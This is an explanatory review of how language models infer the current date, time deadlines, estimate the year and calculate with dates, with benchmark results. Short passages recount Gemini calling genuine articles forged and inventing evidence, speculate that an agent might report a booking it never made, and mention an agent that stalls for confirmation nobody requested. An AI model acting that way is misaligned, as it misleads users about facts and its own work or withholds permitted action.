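# How well language models reason about deadlines, expiring options and the timing of action

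## How a language model learns the time, and what acting on time requires

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it, one small unit at a time. Companies and private users now give these models tasks with deadlines, such as paying a bill before it is due or accepting an offer before it expires. Doing this well requires knowing roughly what time it is, noticing that time has passed, and acting neither too early nor too late. People do most of this without effort because they experience time passing. A language model, by contrast, has no internal clock and "can only infer time from context", according to *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026).

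A language model reads and writes in tokens, many of which are shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of technical details about one of the company's models, equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words. On its own, a model only turns one text into another. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a web browser or a calendar, sees the result, and continues until the task is complete. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it messages and runs its tools. Claude Code and Codex, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI write software, are harnesses. Almost everything a model can learn about the current time comes through the harness, so the same model can have much more information about the time in some products than in others.

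Wall-clock time is time as a clock in the world measures it. A model's own activity runs in tokens, which don't reliably track wall-clock time. Between messages the model computes nothing, a condition that *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls the standby state. If nobody writes the time down, a pause of four seconds and a pause of four days look the same in the conversation. The length of a user's message doesn't show how long the pause was, since a user can paste a page in a second or spend an hour on five words. While the model is writing, its output gives a rough measure of time (at 50 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens take two minutes), but the model would have to know its speed, which depends on the provider's hardware and load. Outside a test, the world keeps changing while the model writes, but some tests avoid the problem by stopping the simulated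 world, a set-up that *Realtime-Bench* (2026) calls a paused clock.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant, on a Wednesday morning in summer, to book a hotel room in Vienna. The hotel is holding a room for three nights at €140 a night until 18:00 on Friday, after which the rate rises to €160. The booking is non-refundable and the traveller's employer has not yet approved the leave, so the traveller tells the assistant to book only after the approval arrives by email. The held price is an expiring option, a choice that is open now and lapses at a set time.

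### Where a model can find the time

The oldest source is the training data, the text from which the model learned. It contains nothing after the training cutoff, so at best the model can infer that the present is later than the latest events in the data, but not how much later. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the training cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026 and undertakes not to retire before 1 September 2027. The model may therefore be answering questions two months after its data ends, or fourteen. (Anthropic also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, which for this model is also June 2026.) An assistant managing a hotel hold needs to know whether it is Wednesday or Friday, which it cannot work out from the training data.

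A harness can state the date in the instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's web and mobile apps do this at the start of every conversation, in the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's first message. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the November version of that prompt has a slot that software fills with the current date and time. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from that later date. These prompts do not apply to the company's API, the interface through which developers' own programs call the model, so developers have to supply the date there. By contrast, Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, got the correct date from GPT-5 through OpenAI's API without supplying one. A date in the opening instructions becomes outdated unless the harness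 refreshes it, so the instructions in a conversation that began on Wednesday still give Wednesday's date on Friday afternoon.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a host system that writes the wall-clock time at the start of every message, whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool. For example, the stamp 2025-12-04T10:22:44Z means 10:22:44 on 4 December 2025 in UTC, the world's reference time. Subtracting one stamp from another gives the time between two messages. In a simpler variant, the host calculates this gap and writes it in directly. However, if the agent works for forty minutes after the last message, the last stamp is forty minutes old.

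A clock tool gives an agent the time only when the agent calls it. *Time MCP Server*, a small program built on a common standard for connecting models to tools, has one function that returns the current time and another that converts times between zones. Open WebUI's *temporal awareness* documents a chat program that provides both a clock tool and slots for the date, time and weekday in its prompts. Requests that come from a timer or another program, with no browser involved, get the server's local time, which may well be UTC. Vienna is two hours ahead of UTC in summer, so if the server's clock reads 16:30 UTC, it is 18:30 in Vienna and the hotel stopped holding the price half an hour ago.

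A model can also estimate elapsed time from traces that nobody put there for timekeeping. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found them throughout the logs of coding agents: test programs that print how many seconds they ran, file listings and build logs with dates, and the agent's own earlier remarks about how long something should take. An agent that lists the same folder twice can compare the dates on the newest files and work out roughly how much time has passed. A chat about hotels contains far fewer of these clues than a programming session.

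These sources differ in how much work they leave to the model. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways an agent can learn the time. The harness can provide a clock tool for the agent to call, write the current date into the request, put a completed clock reading in the record beforehand, or state whether the event's date has passed. The user can also name a date from which to answer. In the hotel example, a model told "it is 15:35 UTC" has to convert the time and compare it with the deadline, whereas a model told "the hold expires in 25 minutes" only has to decide what to do.

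### The action window

The action window runs from the first moment at which an action is useful or allowed to the last. If the employer's approval arrives at 14:00 on Friday, the window for the booking is 14:00 to 18:00. Windows that open with an event and close at a set time are common, and they are awkward because the agent has to watch its inbox as well as the clock. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) covers both kinds of condition by defining an action as due at a given step if the task is still valid and its condition for execution holds at that step. If the traveller cancels the trip at 15:00, the task is no longer valid, so nothing is due at 16:00 even though the hotel would still honour the price.

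| Outcome | What it means | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| On time | The action falls inside the window | The agent books at 15:10 on Friday for €420 |
| Premature | The action comes before the window opens | The agent books on Wednesday, the employer refuses the leave, and the traveller loses €420 |
| Missed | The window closes with no action | 18:00 passes and the agent has done nothing |
| Late | The action comes after the window has closed, while the purpose survives | The agent books at 18:20 for €480 |
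| Obsolete | The action or advice comes after its reason has expired | On Monday the agent reminds the traveller to confirm the room by 18:00 on Friday |

The categories overlap a little. Every late booking is also a missed one, because the agent had not acted by 18:00. The late attempt can reduce the damage or add to it, depending on the case. An action can become obsolete before the deadline, as with the trip called off at 15:00. A booking inside the window can also be premature, if waiting another hour would have brought something worth the risk.

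Su and colleagues' definition of a correct answer also covers cases where advice is obsolete and the agent doesn't know what the user did. On Monday, the agent's record may contain the plan to book but nothing about what happened next. The traveller might have booked by telephone or let the offer go. The agent should treat Friday as past and the outcome as unknown, and ask what happened. Assuming that the booking went through and assuming that it is still to come are different mistakes.

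### From the clock to the booking

To act on time, an agent has to know the present time, compare it with the deadline, keep the intention in mind, decide whether to act now, and finish in time. Failure at each step produces a different kind of error.

If the agent works from the date in Wednesday's instructions, it will conclude on Friday at 17:30 that two days remain and miss the deadline, even though it reasoned correctly from the wrong date. If it instead mistakes Friday morning for Saturday, it will tell the traveller that the offer has lapsed and give up a price the hotel is still holding.

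An agent may also know the correct time but misjudge when the deadline falls. If the server clock correctly reads 16:30 UTC and the agent compares that with "18:00" as if both were Vienna time, it thinks it has ninety minutes left when the hold expired half an hour ago. Calendar mistakes, such as reading "Friday" in an old message as the coming Friday, are errors of the same kind.

Keeping the intention in mind requires what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at a later time or when a later event occurs. The agent's prospective memory fails if the approval arrives at 14:00 and it reads the email, thanks the employer and files it without connecting it with the hotel, even though it could have recited the instruction word for word if asked. The opposite failure is acting on an intention after it has served its purpose, as when an agent that has already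 booked sees a second email about the leave and books again. A model also does nothing between calls, so at 17:00 on Friday it cannot remember anything unless a message, a timer or some other event makes the harness run it.

Remembering a task is separate from deciding to act on it. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, stress that something related to a task may bring it to mind without making it due. In the hotel case, an email from the employer on Thursday saying that the request is under review should remind the agent of the room, but the agent should not book it yet. An agent that books then is acting too early, even though it has the time, the deadline and the intention right. An overcautious agent makes the opposite mistake if it keeps waiting for a confirmation that nobody asked for when the approval has arrived and the hold has an hour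 left.

Finally, the action itself takes time. The latest safe start is the deadline minus the time the remaining work needs. If the deadline is 18:00 and logging in, entering the card and confirming take four minutes, the latest safe start is 17:56. An agent that begins at 17:58 will finish two minutes late.

Bei and colleagues borrow a related division from psychology, which splits prospective remembering into forming an intention, retaining it, initiating the action and executing it. These stages cover the later part of the chain. A language model also needs the two steps about the clock, because it cannot take a sense of the date for granted.

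If the booking record is still empty on Friday evening, any of the five steps could have failed, and each failure has a different remedy: a clock, a time-zone rule, a task list, better judgment or an earlier start. A booking made on time doesn't show that every step worked, either. An agent that wrongly believes it is Thursday, sees the approval and books at once is on time by luck. One way to locate a fault is to do one of the steps for the agent and see whether the error goes away. The five conditions of Su and colleagues do this for the first two steps.

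### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester writes 100 cases like the hotel hold and asks an agent in each whether to book now or wait. The agent should book now in 20 of them. In the other 80 it should not, because the approval has not come, the trip is off, or the room is already booked. The agent correctly books in 16 of the 20 and wrongly books in 8 of the 80.

The miss rate is the share of due actions that the agent failed to take, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Recall is the share of due actions that it did take, 16 out of 20, or 80%. A false alarm is an action taken when nothing is due, and the agent did this in 8 of the 80 cases where nothing was due, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Precision is the share of the agent's actions that were right, here 16 of its 24 bookings, or 67%.

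If a test scores only misses, an agent with no sense of time can get a perfect score by booking in every case. Liu and Gabriel note that scoring recall alone would encourage "spamming actions for every time step", and that scoring precision alone rewards an agent for doing too little. An agent that books only once, in the clearest case, has a precision of 100% but misses 19 of its 20 deadlines. Accuracy is not much better as a measure, since an agent that never books is right in 80 cases out of 100.

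Two combined scores get round this. Liu and Gabriel use F1, which for TP correct actions, FP false alarms and FN misses is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For the agent above, that is 32 / (32 + 8 + 4), or 73%. Cheng and colleagues, whose agents choose between calling a tool and answering directly, instead average two rates, how often the agent acts when it should and how often it refrains when it should. That gives (80% + 90%) / 2, or 85%.

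| Agent | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books in 16 due cases and 8 others | 20% | 10% | 67% | 73% | 85% |
| Always books | 0% | 100% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Books once, correctly | 95% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Never books | 100% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 50% |

The average gives 50% to anyone who always acts or never acts, whatever the mix of cases. F1 changes with the mix. If booking were due in 50 of the 100 cases, the agent that always books would score 67% on F1, so an F1 score means little without the share of cases in which something was due. False-alarm figures are also hard to compare, because their denominators differ. One of the two benchmarks in Bei and colleagues uses one minus precision, which is the share of actions that were wrong. The 8 wrong bookings would give a false-alarm rate of 33% under that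 definition and 10% under the one above.

All these scores also give misses and false alarms fixed weights, whereas the traveller would weight them by the money lost. A missed hold costs €60 if the room is still available at the higher rate, and a wrong booking can cost the full €420. At those prices, the agent in the first row loses €240 through misses and up to €3,360 through false alarms. The agent that never books, which has an F1 of zero, loses €1,200.

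## What date a model takes it to be

When its context doesn't give the date, a language model that has to name the year gives the one its training made most likely, usually a year close to its training cutoff. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that OLMo 2, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, gives 2023, the year its training data ends. That answer was already wrong when Ai2 published its technical report on OLMo 2 in 2024.

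A model that gives its cutoff year as the current year leaves out the delay before its release and the time it spends in service. If people use Claude Fable 5.1 evenly over its guaranteed year of service, the average question will reach it around March 2027, nine months after its data ends, so 2027 is a slightly better guess than 2026.

A model's guess about the date matters even when the harness supplies the correct one, because a model with a strong expectation about the year may dismiss it.

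### Why the estimate runs early

A corpus collected in mid-2026 contains sixteen years of writing about 2010 but only a few months of writing about the spring of 2026. The public training data for OLMo 2 shows this imbalance. In the web text that makes up most of its pre-training (the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text), the phrase "In [year]" occurs most often with 2008. In the smaller, cleaner set that Ai2 used to finish pre-training, the most common year is 2010.

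The way companies collect text adds to the effect. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that accuracy on questions about the news fell faster around September 2021 in every model it tested. It hypothesizes that many corpora over-represent the years before then, partly because more websites have blocked web crawlers since ChatGPT appeared. Even a recent web crawl contains many old pages, as Ai2's *Knowledge cutoffs* points out, and the software that removes near-duplicates can make it unclear which version of a page is kept.

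A model's knowledge therefore becomes sparse before the official cutoff. *NeoQA* (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without letting it look anything up. Its reported cutoff was December 2023, but its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023. Models also tend to place their own cutoffs too early. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic lists January 2025. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, while Anthropic lists August 2023.

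### Reading the year from verb tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure what year a model takes it to be. Their associative test gives the model the words "In [year] there", without mentioning the present, and records how likely each next word is. After "In 1960 there", the most likely word is "was", which implies that the present is later than 1960. After a year well in the future, the most likely word is "will".

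For each year y, let p_y(past) be the combined probability of "was" and "were", and p_y(future) that of "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year in the tested range for which

p_y(past) < p_y(future).

The present-tense forms count towards the future because "In 2027 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". Together, the five words received over 90% of the probability, on average, in each of the 13 models tested.

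All 13 were base models, which had gone through pre-training only. Their associative year was off from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months. An older method, from *Dated Data* (2024), was off by 2.71 years. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, to look for the date at which dated text becomes harder to predict.

| Base model | Training data ends | Year from verb tense | Date from perplexity |
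|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| Llama3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, because *Dated Data* set out to measure how recent a model's copy of a particular source is. A model trained in 2023 on old copies of Wikipedia does have an early cutoff for Wikipedia, so some of the 2.71 years probably reflects a correct measurement of the age of those copies.

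Eight of the 13 associative years fell before the cutoff year, four matched it and one came after. That is surprisingly good for data in which 2008 is the most common year, probably because the test compares tenses within a single year. The corpus may contain few sentences about 2023, but that matters little if most of them are in the present or future tense. A version of the test that also names a month had an average error of 0.75 years. OLMo2-7B, whose result was January 2029, accounted for over half of that error.

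The result held when the wording changed, including in sentences where the verb comes before the year, but not when the year was no longer given as a number. When van Adrichem and colleagues used openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026 without naming it, the four OLMo 2 models tested this way favored the past tense throughout, even for events after their cutoff. So the associative year looks more like a link between written years and verb forms than a general estimate of the current date.

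### Asking for the year

In the declarative test, the model is prompted directly for the current year in ten ways, such as with a request for a story about the current year that begins with the year. The declarative current year is the average of the model's most probable answers to the ten prompts, rounded to a whole year.

OLMo 2 gave a consistent year only after fine-tuning. At the end of pre-training, the one-billion-parameter version's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations to follow instructions, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of 60%.

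To find out what had made the difference, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave one consistent answer, but that answer was 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, such as 200 years, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly that amount. It seems that learning to follow instructions makes a model settle on one year, and that the years in the example conversations largely determine which one.

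The associative year arises earlier in training. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, it moved from 2021 to 2023 when Ai2 switched to the second set of pre-training data, and fine-tuning then changed it little.

### Looking inside, and trying to move the year

After fine-tuning, the two measures agree to within a year or so, so both might rely on one stored date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by changing OLMo2-7B's internal activity while it ran. For the associative test, they found that a single direction in the model's internal activity at the last token of the year controls the tense. When they copied the value along this direction from a run on one year into a run on another, the predicted verb usually changed to match the copied year. The model gets the tense from the year in a similar way to how models recall a city's country.

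The declarative test showed no such consistent pattern. Switching off small parts of the network showed which parts affected the answer, but these changed with the prompt's wording. The answers to "What is the date today?" and "Current year:" depended on different tokens and layers. The most influential position was often the first token, whatever the word. This negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one because it comes from one model and the measurement tracked only the opening digits "202", so it could not have detected a change from 2023 to 2026.

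If different mechanisms produce the two years, a method that updates one might not update the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with target years between 1900 and 2250.

| Method | Declared year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| State the year in the system prompt (351 target years) | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tune on shifted years (8 targets) | Within one year for all 8 | Correct for 1 |
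| Edit the weights to change the declared year (8 targets) | Correct for all 8 | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Edit the weights to change the associative year (8 targets) | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all 8 |

The 94.6% figure comes from a model that had seen a system prompt with the year during fine-tuning. Without that training, the same model declared the correct year for 50.7% of the targets, so a model has to learn to use a date line. Newer and larger models often don't need this extra training. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family declared the correct year every time, but the associative year followed the prompt in only 0.6% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.1% for the 9-billion one and 53.3% for the 27-billion one. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did better on the associative test than the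 27-billion one.

The small OLMo 2 model scored 1.7%, but its associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt stated. Only 12 of the 351 target years fall in that range, so it could not have scored above 3.4%. The model's data runs up to 2023, and nearly all the failures come from prompts that state distant years, such as 1912 or 2190. An assistant in service needs to shift its assumed year by one to three years. The associative year was correct when the prompt stated 2029, but it was 2020 when the prompt stated 2017.

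### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of a model disputing the date is an anecdote from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. By his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he gave it articles and images as proof, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as evidence.

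Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. With the tool on, the model looked up the news and accepted that it was 2025. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Karpathy also thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If so, the prompt may have contained an old date, and the user's claim would have conflicted with both the model's instructions and its training data, with no way for the model to check. Some suspicion would be reasonable in that position, since people do send models fabricated images, but inventing evidence of forgery is harder to excuse. This was one person's conversation with a pre-release model, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens.

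Users had described similar errors earlier in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum. One describes sharing a security camera picture and being told that the year on it was wrong. Another reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's consumer app but gave a date in May 2024 in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. If that is right, the difference came from the harness around the model.

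The reports continued into 2026. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul describes a model that mistook a 2026 date in a log for a bug. Users who opened Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning summaries in February 2026 found it treating real news from that year as satire or simulated search results. In one case it took the current date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing how it handled hypothetical scenarios. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of reasoning about the date.

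These are anecdotes too, and nobody has established the cause. One possible cause is that in text from before 2025, dates in 2026 appear mainly in forecasts, plans and fiction, so a model given such a date may well continue as if the text were fiction. An agent that takes the situation for an exercise may also treat the deadline as part of the exercise. If told that it is Friday and the hotel hold lapses at 18:00, it could write a plausible account of booking the room without actually booking it.

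### Newer models

Nobody seems to have tested systematically whether models released since mid-2026 still argue about the date. The nearest recent evidence concerns which year's facts they give when a question leaves the date open. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct answer to thousands of questions. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, November 2026) asked 67 models about old addresses. At least 20 had learned of the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to questions that gave no date. Adding just a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

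A model can have current facts and still answer as though it were an earlier year, which Phan and Nguyen call the temporal default. They cite related work by Hossain and colleagues (2026), which tested four open base models on who holds a given office. In 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, the models rated an earlier holder as more likely than a later one whose name they could produce. Stating the date in one line corrected 61% to 81% of those errors.

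For some models, the supplied date is still long after the knowledge cutoff. In its guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google gives the model's cutoff as January 2025, the same as for Gemini 3 Flash, and tells developers to use search for anything later. In December 2026, search therefore has to cover 23 months.

### What developers advise

The standard advice is to write the current date into the system prompt. The developer tanaikech found in *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (June 2025) that Gemini 2.5 Flash lacked the current date when a program called it through Google's API, and concluded that including the time with the instructions was enough to correct this.

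Google's *Prompting strategies* goes further for Gemini 3 Flash. It recommends instructing the model to follow the supplied date and time when it writes search queries, ending with "Remember it is 2026 this year." It also suggests stating that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. The emphasis on search queries makes sense because a model that assumes it is 2024 may put "2024" into the query, receive old pages and find its assumption confirmed. Puneet_Sai had complained of such outdated results in *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*. If the model is also told its cutoff, it can explain unfamiliar news as having happened since then. Developers who copy Google's sentence word for word will need to update the year on 1 January 2027.

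A date that a developer adds to a prompt can conflict with one the provider has already inserted. OpenAI's API inserts one, as Willison noticed with GPT-5. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a test from February 2026 that was meant to run as if it were always 6 February. The developer gave four models that date, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash reported it back. GPT-5 mini instead reported 12 February, the date OpenAI had inserted, and explained that a system message outranks a developer's instruction. Each model was tried only once, but the result shows why developers should find out what the provider inserts before relying on a date of their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), cited by Phan and Nguyen, found that changing only the inserted date moved scores by up to 14 points even on benchmarks that have nothing to do with time.

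### Whether the split matters once the date is there

The year implied by a model's choice of verb probably matters little for a task with an explicit deadline. An agent that reads "Friday, 14:10" and compares it with 18:00 is using the text in front of it, and the verb it would choose after "In 2026 there" has no obvious effect on that comparison. The declared year is also the one developers can set with a single line.

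The split is more likely to cause trouble when the task gives the model no reason to check the date. The model may write in the autumn of 2026 that the 2026 World Cup "will take place", put an old year into a search query, or name a province that no longer exists. In each case the prompt gives one year, but the model writes as if it were another, out of habit from pre-training. Phan and Nguyen saw something like this in a follow-up on 80 addresses. With reasoning off and the current date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With reasoning on and the date at the start of the question, seven of eight models never did so. Because both the reasoning setting and the position of the date changed, these figures do not separate their effects, although for most models the date worked better in the question than in the system prompt.

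The associative year may explain these failures, but no experiment has yet shown that it does. Recalling a province is a different task from choosing a verb, and van Adrichem and colleagues could not cleanly recover the associative year from models' knowledge of events. Their edited models could be used to test the link directly. If moving the associative year to 2029 also changed the years those models put into search queries, the split would matter for agents, and a date in the system prompt would not be enough to remove it.

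## Calculating with dates and durations given in text

An agent that knows it is 14:10 on Friday still has to work out that a hold expiring at 18:00 has three hours and fifty minutes left. Researchers usually test this step with short written questions, most of which fall into four kinds. The date-arithmetic question below comes from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the other three are illustrations.

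| Kind | Question | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The employer approved the leave before the traveller booked. The rate rose after the booking. Did the approval come before the rise? | Yes: approval, booking, rise |
| Date arithmetic | How many days are there between February 25 and March 10, 2024? | 14: four to February 29, because 2024 is a leap year, then ten more |
| Duration | A night train leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 06:15. How long is the journey? | 7 h 35 min: 1 h 20 min to midnight, then 6 h 15 min |
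| Overlapping intervals | One meeting runs from 10:00 to 11:30 and another from 11:00 to 12:15. For how long do they overlap? | 30 minutes, from the later start (11:00) to the earlier end (11:30) |

Some tests use a stricter definition of overlap, from Allen's interval algebra, a logical system that distinguishes 13 possible relations between two intervals. In the version that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, X overlaps Y if

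X_start < Y_start < X_end < Y_end.

The two meetings satisfy this, since 10:00 < 11:00 < 11:30 < 12:15. If the second meeting began at exactly 11:30, the first would "meet" it. If it began at 11:45, the first would come "before" it, leaving someone who attends both fifteen minutes to get from one to the other.

### From TimeBench to current models

Three collections from 2024 became standard. TimeBench (Chu and colleagues) covers ten earlier benchmarks, and TRAM (Wang and Zhao) combines ten datasets, mostly as multiple-choice questions. Test of Time (Fatemi and colleagues) has one part on arithmetic and another on the logic of events. A program generates the questions in the second part so that models can't have memorized the answers.

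GPT-4 scored 54.2% on the arithmetic part of Test of Time in 2024. By November 2025, GPT-5-mini scored 88.2%, as Li and Carenini (2025) found in *BeDiscovER*. Much of the improvement seems to come from training models to reason at length before they answer. Qwen3-32B, which has that training, scored 81.6%, while three models without it scored about 30%.

Scores also depend on the form of the answer. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reran the older tests and reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 95.2% on TRAM's multiple-choice questions but 67.0% on its short-answer ones. GPT-5 nano fell from 89.4% to 43.6%. GPT-5 nano also scored 32.0% on Test of Time, but the scoring program for that test marks an answer wrong if it can't read the format, so some of these errors may be formatting errors. Both are small models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 probably do better.

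Putting events in order is harder when they are scattered through ordinary prose. Li and Carenini measured an F1 of 43.4% for GPT-5-mini on pairs of events in news articles, against 70.2% for the best system trained specifically for the task. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) asked five models to name the Allen relation between every two events in each of 360 stories. The best, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right on 75% of the pairs for which it gave a usable answer, and GPT-6-Luna on 73%. Always answering "before" would have been right on about 60% of the same pairs. The models recognized fairly well when one event preceded or contained another, but almost never identified a partial overlap. Even DeepSeek's model gave no usable answer for 40% of all pairs, mostly because it wrote rows of the answer table with a symbol too many or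 too few.

Language models can get even short questions wrong when they involve clock changes. When the clocks go forward, the minute after 1:59 can be 3:00. When they go back, an hour repeats, so a hold that expires "at 02:30" that night could expire at either of two times an hour apart. On 500 naturally worded questions about clock changes, time zones and similar complications, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* reports scores of 73.2% for GPT-5 nano and 57.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The limit of 128 output tokens left the models little room to work through each question.

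### Whether arithmetic and meaning are separate abilities

Designers of these tests commonly divide reasoning about time into temporal arithmetic (calculating with dates and times) and temporal semantics (understanding relations such as before, after and because). If temporal arithmetic is a single ability, practice on one set of date calculations should help with another. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*.

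They split both TRAM and Test of Time into an arithmetic and a semantic part, making four sets of questions. They then trained six open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately. In training, a model wrote several solutions to each question and received a reward for those with the correct answer. They tested every trained model on all four sets.

Training raised accuracy on the set used for training by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points, averaged over the six models. On the other benchmark's set of the same kind, accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. Training on TRAM's date calculations had almost no effect on accuracy on those in Test of Time.

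The main exception was within TRAM, where training on arithmetic raised the semantic score by 11.1 points. Abbood and colleagues read the responses and found that this gain came largely from better formatting. Both parts of TRAM use the same prompt and require a letter as the answer, so a model that learned to format its answer correctly in one part also scored higher in the other. The training method is unlikely to be the obstacle to transfer, because it produces gains that carry over between mathematics benchmarks.

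They also reversed the reward, so that models learned to give wrong answers. Models trained this way on Test of Time's arithmetic set lost 26 points of accuracy on it. The losses spread to other sets more than the gains had, but were still mostly limited to the set used in training.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* reports a similar result for clock changes and time zones. After training on 60,011 computer-generated questions, four models scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new questions from the same generator. On the naturally worded questions, the models with valid results scored 36.6% to 45.2%.

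Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, using a published scale from 0 to 5 and above. The ratings didn't follow the usual division between semantic and arithmetic questions. In Test of Time, 679 semantic questions had a quantitative demand of 3 or more, compared with 41 arithmetic ones, partly because some semantic questions require counting events or working out how long something lasted. Across 8,530 training questions from nine datasets, quantitative reasoning was the single highest demand in 15 questions and logical reasoning in one.

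When Abbood and colleagues trained models on questions chosen for their quantitative or logical demands, the largest gains were in everyday knowledge, knowledge of the social sciences and humanities, and verbal comprehension. They also tried training on 428 demanding calculation and logic problems unrelated to time. The models improved at both calculation and logic, but their average accuracy on questions about time fell by only 0.06 points. Abbood and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks largely reward "remembering how time typically works". For example, knowing that a degree takes years and a lecture about an hour can settle a multiple-choice question without any calculation.

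The evidence is stronger for the failure to transfer than for the finding about knowledge, which depends on the ratings. A second rater, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rated the demand for everyday knowledge 1.59 levels lower on average than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o seems to have counted a question's subject as required knowledge even when the prompt supplied the facts. With Gemini's ratings, the largest gains were in the social sciences and humanities instead, but quantitative and logical reasoning still barely improved.

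Larger models may also behave differently. In a trial with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, training on TRAM's arithmetic questions raised the score on Test of Time's arithmetic questions by 3.7 points. Calculation is also still relevant. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) found in *Time to Revisit Exact Match* that correct final answers on Test of Time more often came with correct sums in the written reasoning.

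### Converting between calendars, with and without code

In the Chinese lunar calendar, 1 June 2024 was the 25th day of the fourth month. Ten days later was the 6th day of the fifth month, because the fourth month had 29 days. Some lunar months have 30, so a model has to know the length of the month to add ten days correctly.

Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) built *SPAN*, a set of 37,380 questions that each involve two calendars. In some, the model is given today's date in one calendar and must work out the date up to ten days or weeks away in the other. Others concern the date of a festival up to five years away. One calendar is always the Gregorian, and the other is Chinese, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian or Shaka (an Indian calendar). The reference dates run from 1960 to 2060.

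| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six models without tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.69% |
| OpenAI o1, a reasoning model, without tools | 59.29% |
| GPT-4o writing code that calls a calendar converter | 95.31% |

Without tools, the six models did much worse on future dates than on past ones, which matters for questions about deadlines. They were also 4 to 17 points less accurate when converting dates into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. Miao and colleagues suggest that training text contains more conversions from Gregorian dates.

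The 34.5% is probably inflated, because some of the questions are yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is always "yes", and a model that agreed with everything would get all of them right. The agent that scored 95.31% called the same converter that produced the correct answers, so it only had to turn the question into the right call and add or subtract the days. This setup is still realistic, since a developer can also give an agent a reliable calendar library. Most of the remaining errors came from code that failed to run or contained a small logical mistake.

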